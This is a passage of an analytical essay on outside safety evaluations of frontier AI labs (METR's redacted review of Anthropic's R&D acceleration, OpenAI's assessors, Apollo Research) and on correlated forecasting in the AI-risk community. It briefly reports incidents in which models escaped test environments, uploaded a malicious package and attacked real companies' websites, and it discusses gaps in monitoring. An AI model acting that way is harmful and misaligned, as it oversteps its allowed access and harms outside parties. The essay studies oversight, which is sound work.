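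Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects to the assessments' narrow scopes and to assessors' lack of access to Slack, where employees talk to one another. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports Von Arx's view that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. Losing that help is a serious problem when the inquiry is divided, because an assessor may learn through casual conversation of a danger that nobody was assigned to examine. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

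The company being assessed also had a large part in deciding how to divide the work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors in September. One of the principles gives OpenAI time to fix problems before publication. This arrangement has advantages, since OpenAI knows its own systems best and it is better to fix a problem than to publish it. But a company has little reason to invite assessors into an area where it expects to do badly.

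### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has studied the speed of progress at Anthropic. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions.

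Earlier reviews show why it matters whether outsiders see the evidence or only the verdict. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR based its agreement on its own tests and on the absence of any report that the model had automated a key field. Someone who compared only the two verdicts would not have learned that METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

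METR then reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed this review, though it made no redactions. METR also had extensive non-public data for its review of the section on automated research, so the two reviews rested on very different amounts of evidence.

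The second review revealed a gap between what Anthropic knew and what it published. The company had said publicly that AI sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

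A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold. So the August report understated the acceleration but reached the right conclusion about immediate danger.

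According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also made its own estimate for October, which was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The interval, about 1.3 to 3, is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

However, readers cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can judge how much they are taking on trust. But they can't tell how strong the hidden evidence is or whether another evaluator's conclusion relies on the same data,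 and they would need to know both to combine the two evaluators' conclusions.

METR's measurement could not by itself settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold in its policy, because someone also had to decide how to apply the policy to the measurement. Cotra (2026) did this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the day after METR published. Cotra works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. The policy requires that the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met both conditions, but stressed that this was a personal view. Cotra notes that Anthropic had written in a securities filing earlier that week only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

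### What nobody has the job of judging

Specialists can each check their own part carefully and still miss a danger that arises between the parts. Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model. These procedures include whether its monitors cover every use and how it reacts to an alarm. If an evaluator tests the model and a security team checks the monitors, both could do their jobs well while nobody checks what happens after an alarm.

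Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify the safety claims that developers make. This gives each evaluator a clear question and makes it harder for a company to dismiss an unwelcome answer as irrelevant. But unless evaluators can add their own claims, dangers that the company has made no claim about could go unexamined. A company could also quote favorable reports accurately and still leave readers too confident in its overall case for safety. Suppose that case needs four claims to be true, and four evaluators are each 90% confident in a different one. The chance that all four are true could be as high as 90%, but it could also be as low as 60%.

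Evaluations can also fail together. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases in which models had reached the open internet during tests. In one case a model uploaded a malicious software package, and in another a model attacked a real company's website. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside partner had built all the tests involved, and treats the four cases as a single problem in the supply of evaluations. A shared supplier explains how the models reached the internet better than it explains what they did next, which varied from model to model.

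There is a similar risk on a larger scale with METR, which works at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Its methods could miss the same problem at both companies, so favorable reports on both would not be independent evidence. Using a variety of evaluators would help if their methods really differed and each could recognize a good objection from another.

METR has also come closest to addressing the whole question. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers gave it access to their most capable internal models and information about how they used AI, how they monitored it and how fast it was improving. METR assessed each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, so it could consider the speed of improvement, behavior and monitoring together. It could disclose non-public information only with the developers' approval.

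An organization that studies several parts and then judges the links between them may carry the same mistake through every step, which is a reason to have a second group judge the links separately. The second group would not need to repeat the tests, but it would need to see the unredacted evidence. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will see Transluce's unredacted evidence and could compare it with what the other assessors find. But the committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's foundation, so the public would still rely on a group tied to OpenAI to judge how the parts fit together.

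## Whether AI risk researchers could agree too early

A second group of judges is a useful check only if it could reach a different answer from the first. If both groups read the same reports, know the same people and consult the same AI models, they may agree because they share a mistake. In the network models, a community is most likely to settle on an inferior option when it has few researchers, each result is weak evidence and the options are nearly equal. The risk also depends on whether an abandoned option still produces evidence and how fast results spread.

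AI risk researchers could agree too early on a factual question, such as how soon AI will be able to do research without people, or on which safety methods to pursue. The conditions don't apply equally to both kinds of agreement.

### How well the conditions fit

Large simulated communities rarely settle on a wrong answer, because every member runs trials. In AI risk research, far more people have opinions than produce evidence, and only a few outside organizations can examine what happens inside the leading AI companies. The field is therefore less protected against a shared mistake than its size would suggest.

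Averaging forecasts also improves accuracy less when the forecasters rely on the same sources. If *n* forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is *r*, averaging their forecasts is as accurate as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* = 0.3, averaging either a hundred or a thousand forecasts is about as accurate as averaging 3.3 independent ones.

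Nobody can measure *r* for forecasts of catastrophe yet, because the errors are still unknown. Shorter-term forecasts suggest *r* is not small. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters, AI experts and the public all expected slower progress than occurred, so averaging the three groups would not have removed the error. But this was one surprise in one period, and a single surprise can make almost everyone wrong in the same direction.

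Some evidence suggests that people who forecast AI progress are an unusual group. Epoch AI describes the respondents to one survey about AI progress in 2025 as junior, with fairly short timelines and high estimates of the risk of catastrophe. About half of the survey's questions concerned tests related to automating AI research, which matter most to people who already think this automation will strongly affect what happens.

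Judging how insular the field is would also require knowing who reviews whose work, who funds it, and who had seen whose forecasts before making their own. Data on the last point are almost entirely missing. Funding totals would not help much, because ten organizations that depend on one donor can all lose their money when that donor changes its mind. Only a breakdown by donor and approach would show that risk.

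A single result can be influential but imprecise. METR's November 2026 estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled uses an internal index that combines scores on many tests. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 after. The 95% confidence interval for the speed-up was 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tests are, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 would mean almost no change in pace.

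Rival views of AI risk differ widely about what will happen this century, but they often agree about the near future, where researchers can check them. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. But when the institute asked how long a task AI could handle at that success rate by the end of 2026, the three medians were 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours. A result of about 3.2 hours would have been almost no help in judging whether 2028 or 2037 was more realistic.

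Zollman's agents stay wrong permanently because they stop testing the better option. Of the model's conditions, this one fits AI risk research worst, at least for matters of fact. AI companies keep building models whatever forecasters believe, so someone who concludes that superhuman AI is decades away still sees new ones every few months. Evidence against a mistaken forecast of AI progress is therefore likely to appear.

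Safety methods are more like the options in a bandit model. If researchers and funders all gave up on a method for understanding what happens inside AI models, nobody would learn whether it works on the next generation of models. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how well a method will work on systems much more capable than today's, so a method could lose support after a few disappointing results that are weak evidence of its long-term value.

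Decisions about AI can also cut off evidence. If governments stopped frontier development because they thought it too dangerous, they would not find out what the next systems would have done. If they wrongly thought it safe and let it continue, they would keep getting evidence, but they might discover their mistake only through a catastrophe. Bandit models usually don't include an outcome bad enough to end the experiment, so they are a poor guide to which of these mistakes to risk.

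### One report, many forecasts

New results reach this community within days. METR published its estimate on November 5, 2026, and Cotra's analysis appeared the next day. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* new forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year. All of them now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. By their definition, this happens roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

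In August the group had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its timelines had become only slightly shorter. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected a superhuman AI researcher soonest, had given a 50% chance that one would arrive before 2029. Later in November, Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest reason for their change. From it, they estimate that AI made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. That is about the result of attributing to AI 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's speed-up of 1.9, though METR offered the 80% as a guess. In August, the most aggressive model from Lifland's group had put the chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November at less than 4%.

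The group then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up that comes with each point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
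| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match an acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |

Most of the methods start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's own figures, so they confirm one another less than they seem to. If METR's index overstated the company's progress, several of the dates would move later together. The staff reports are a partly separate source, though Lifland and colleagues suspect the reports are too optimistic.

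The people are connected too. Cotra works at METR, and thanked Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland for comments on the analysis four days before their own forecast came out. On November 19, *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) cited METR, Cotra and the AI Futures Project, and linked to the forecasting group Sentinel as an example of forecasters surprised by the speed-up. Someone who read all of this could easily think that several groups had independently found the same thing.

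Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2027, and suppose METR's report is three times as likely if this is true as if it is false. Counting the report once raises the reader's credence to 43%, but counting it four times because it appears in four places raises it to 95%.

Cotra added to METR's result by estimating how much AI must be helping each researcher. New ideas are only one cause of progress, since companies also buy more computing power. Doubling overall progress through ideas alone would therefore require ideas to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and computing power matter equally and only labor increases, the output of ideas grows with the square root of labor, so labor has to become four to nine times as productive. Because good ideas also get harder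 to find, Cotra suggested a factor of about ten. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a factor of about 12. The agreement gives some support to METR's estimate, but the staff work for the company whose progress METR was measuring.

### Shared evidence or copying?

Several forecasters moved in the same direction in the same month. That isn't suspicious, because they should have done so if they all saw the same strong evidence. But they would also have moved together if they had merely copied one another.

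A better test is whether forecasters who saw the same evidence still differ as much as Bayes's rule predicts. The rule multiplies each person's odds by the strength of the evidence. Suppose one forecaster gives a claim a 10% probability and another gives it 40%, and both read a report that favors the claim by a factor of 4. The first should rise to 31% and the second to 73%, so their odds should differ by a factor of 6 both before and after the report. If both end up at 50%, the report alone cannot explain the change, unless they disagree about how strong it is. One may have adopted the other's view, or both may have moved toward a number that seemed respectable.

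By this standard, the AI Futures Project's forecast does not look like simple copying. Its members gave chances from 35% to 65% that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, so their highest and lowest odds still differed by a factor of more than 3. Completing the test would require comparing these forecasts with the ones each member gave on the same question in August. Since the members discuss their forecasts and share a model, their agreement would be weak evidence even if each had reasoned perfectly.

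It also helps to see whether forecasters accept evidence against their own forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) were at least willing to report their errors publicly. In February 2026, they scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. At the 65% rate, they wrote, the rapid takeoff they had described for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

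Someone who read the same report and reached a different conclusion is useful for the same reason. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the new forecasts had moved in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz worried that some people were overreacting and that many were only now making a change that statements from Anthropic and OpenAI should have prompted months earlier. If that is right, part of November's movement was social, because people already had the evidence and changed their forecasts when it became normal to do so.

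We don't know whether other people who changed their forecasts after METR's report were responding to its evidence or copying other forecasters. To find out, we would need to know what each of them thought before the report, which other forecasts they had read, and whether they would reverse the change if METR revised its estimate.

METR's redactions make the question harder because they leave most readers like the players in the marble game, who hear one another's guesses without seeing the marbles. Readers cannot respond to the hidden evidence and can only decide how far to trust the people who have seen it.

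### Advice from the same AI models

Two forecasters who have never met can make the same mistake if they ask the same AI model for help. This link would not show up in a list of coauthors or citations. It is also likely to become more common because, according to Alexander, general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the best specialized AI forecasters.

Advice that makes each forecaster more accurate can make the group's average less accurate. Suppose a hundred forecasters estimate a percentage, with independent errors that are typically 10 points, and an AI model has a typical error of 6 points. If each forecaster averages her own estimate with the model's, her typical error falls from 10 points to 5.8. But the typical error of the group's average rises from 1 point to 3. The forecasters' errors mostly cancelled when they worked alone, but now every forecast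 includes half of the model's error. Real forecasters already share many errors, so their average would lose less accuracy than in this example.

AI models may also suggest the same ideas to everyone. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) cites a study in which only about 5% of 4,000 research ideas from language models were not duplicates, and reports that agents built on different families of models are also very similar. Consulting a second company's model may therefore add less independence than it seems to.

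In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) simulated what uniform advice does to a research community. Each of the 100 agents makes 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to do her research, on the same kind of NK landscape that Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson used. AI can advise on ten of the decisions, such as which data analysis to use, but not on the other ten, which might include how to work with patients. Each agent can explore only 5, 10 or 15 of the decisions by herself.

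In each round, an agent has a 10% or 20% chance of looking at her contacts and copying the most successful one if that would improve her score. Otherwise she either asks the AI or tries changing one decision she understands. Depending on the setting, she asks the AI in 12.5% to 87.5% of these remaining rounds. The AI recommends the ten computational decisions of whoever is currently doing best in the whole community, and she adopts them if they improve her score. Fazelpour and colleagues ran each setting 1,000 times and compared it with an identical community without AI.

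Uniform advice reduced the diversity of approaches by 25% on average, but whether this was harmful depended on how separable the two sets of decisions were. When the value of each decision depended on itself and nine others, low or moderate use of AI improved the community's final average score if at least eight of those ten decisions were in the same set. If seven or fewer were, AI made little difference at best and did harm when agents used it a lot. The best researcher's data analysis might work only with her way of recruiting patients, and an agent who rejected it had wasted a round she could have used to explore.

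AI usually helped at first. When agents could explore only five decisions on their own, some of the benefit lasted. When they could explore 15, early gains often turned into losses because the community settled before it had used what its members could find by themselves. This is worrying for a field of capable specialists, because uniform advice could harm them most in the long run while still helping them in the short run.

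Fazelpour and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the AI recommended the decisions of a randomly chosen agent from the top tenth of the community instead of always using the best. This helped only when the two sets of decisions were nearly separate. In the other, the AI found the single change that would most improve the approach of the agent who asked. This helped in a much wider range of conditions, and when agents used it sparingly, it preserved or slightly increased diversity. But that AI has complete information about each agent's approach and perfectly predicts the effect of every change, which no real system can do.

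The parts of the AI risk question are closely linked, so if the simulation applies to it at all, uniform advice would probably not help much. However, the simulated agents can always tell whether a suggestion has improved their work, so bad advice only wastes their time. Someone who asks an AI model about the chance of catastrophe can't check the answer this way and may believe a wrong one for years. The simulation leaves out this danger, which matters most for forecasts, and all the harm in it comes from a narrower search.

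### Many AI agents instead of one

*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo 2026) proposes teams of AI agents that think differently as a remedy. They point out that companies develop and advertise single models, and benchmarks rank models individually, so developers have little incentive to build a varied team. They argue that such a team would explore more hypotheses, keep considering rival ones for longer, and let some agents be bold while others stay careful. These benefits don't depend on the team members being human, and working in groups should be easier for AI agents than for people.

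The argument relies partly on evidence that has not held up well. Singer and Garzino Demo use the standard history of ulcer research, in which one study almost ended work on bacteria, but Radomski and colleagues found that very little such work had been under way before the study. Singer and Garzino Demo also cite Hong and Page's theorem as proof that diverse groups can be expected to outperform experts on hard problems, but the theorem establishes less than that. The case from landscape models is better, because varied searchers in those models get past obstacles that stop searchers who are alike.

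For AI risk, the difficulty is getting agents that really differ. Ten copies of one model with different instructions may argue for the same conclusion in ten styles. And if a human researcher picks the most convincing answer, the team's variety helps only to the extent that the researcher can recognize a good answer.

### Reasons to share more

Experts on AI risk disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert attributed about 67% of all global catastrophic risk to AI if its capabilities progress rapidly, but only about 30% if they progress slowly. Some panelists argued that AI is now so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine, while others saw the main non-AI dangers as large in themselves. Outside the panels, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson rejects the idea of an approaching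 takeoff. In *AI will not "launch" again (Intelligence Explosion II)* (2026), she suggests that one could equally say superintelligence has been under way for the 10,000 years since people began to write.

This disagreement makes it unlikely that everyone will soon share one mistake. But it may do little to help the groups that fund safety research and advise governments if they agree among themselves and have stopped listening to everyone else. A dissenter in Zollman's model protects the community by running trials that others see, not merely by stating an opposing opinion.

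The community's recent record also suggests it has been slow to change its mind rather than too quick. Most forecasters underestimated AI progress for 18 months, and Mowshowitz thinks much of November's change was overdue. Making forecasters more cautious about new evidence could have made both problems worse.

Delay is especially harmful if the short forecasts are right. If a superhuman AI researcher is a year away, withholding a result for two months uses up a sixth of the remaining time. The simulated communities that became more accurate with fewer links often took many times longer to agree. A plan that works whether or not AI research takes off in 2027 would reduce the need for agreement, and Mowshowitz argues that any good plan must work in both cases.

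Another reason for openness is that some companies have a financial interest in the answer. Much of the evidence in November's forecasts came from Anthropic's staff and internal tests, and the company decided which parts METR could publish. In Holman and Bruner's simulations, more links between researchers helped honest researchers outweigh biased ones. Cutting links among outside researchers would leave each of them more dependent on what the companies chose to release.

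### What researchers and funders could do

Recording estimates before discussion takes little effort, and it makes copying visible without hiding any evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel already does something close to this. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of its first three surveys, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, and panelists wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers. If panelists also stated which forecasts they had read and whether they had consulted an AI model, others could trace where their agreement came from. In the example of the hundred forecasters, collecting their estimates first and the AI's separately could keep the typical error at 1 point.

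An exchange under *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows why it helps to write down an estimate before reading other people's. One commenter described their own estimates by naming the forecaster each was closest to, then looked more carefully, corrected the comparison, and admitted that their views were not very stable on reflection. An unstable estimate can easily shift toward a number that someone has already published. If the commenter had written theirs down first, they could still have changed it, but they could also have seen by how much.

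This practice does not prevent the lock-in in Zollman's model, which misleading evidence causes even when everyone interprets it correctly. Preventing that requires someone to keep testing the unpopular option. Funding a minority approach is most valuable when researchers would otherwise stop collecting evidence about it, as they would for an abandoned safety method. It is less valuable for an unpopular forecast of AI progress, which new models will test anyway. For forecasts, a funder would do better to pay for a measurement on which the rival forecasts differ. If a safety method needs a critical mass of researchers, the grant would also have to be large enough to support them.

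Asaria and colleagues have built a setting where researchers could test such policies. In their "society" of about ten thousand AI research agents, lead agents propose projects and compete for computing power. Three judges score each proposal independently, and skeptics can win grants to replicate or refute earlier results. Groups share their work at periodic conferences rather than continuously, so they have time to test different approaches before everyone learns which one is doing best. Several labs that had never exchanged messages tested the same claim about training language models and did not all reach the same answer.

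The society also illustrates how hard it is to fund unusual work. On a 100-point scale, the judge responsible for boldness scored proposals about 12 points lower than the other two judges did. Asaria and colleagues don't know whether bold proposals were scarce or the judge was too harsh. They have not yet compared the society with other ways of organizing the same agents, so its arrangements are promising but unproven.

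Publishing evidence along with conclusions would help most with November's forecasts. Readers could check how strong METR's case was and notice when two forecasts relied on the same data. Linch wants governments to compel companies to release the important evidence that METR had to redact. Anthropic objects that some of this evidence would help other developers move faster. If so, publishing it could bring about the danger it is meant to reveal.

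An evaluator could avoid part of this conflict by publishing two estimates, one based only on the public evidence and one based on everything it saw. If the public evidence supported a speed-up of 1.5 and all the evidence supported 1.9, readers would know how much of the higher figure they were taking on trust. Forecasters who relied on that figure would also know that they shared a source none of them had seen.
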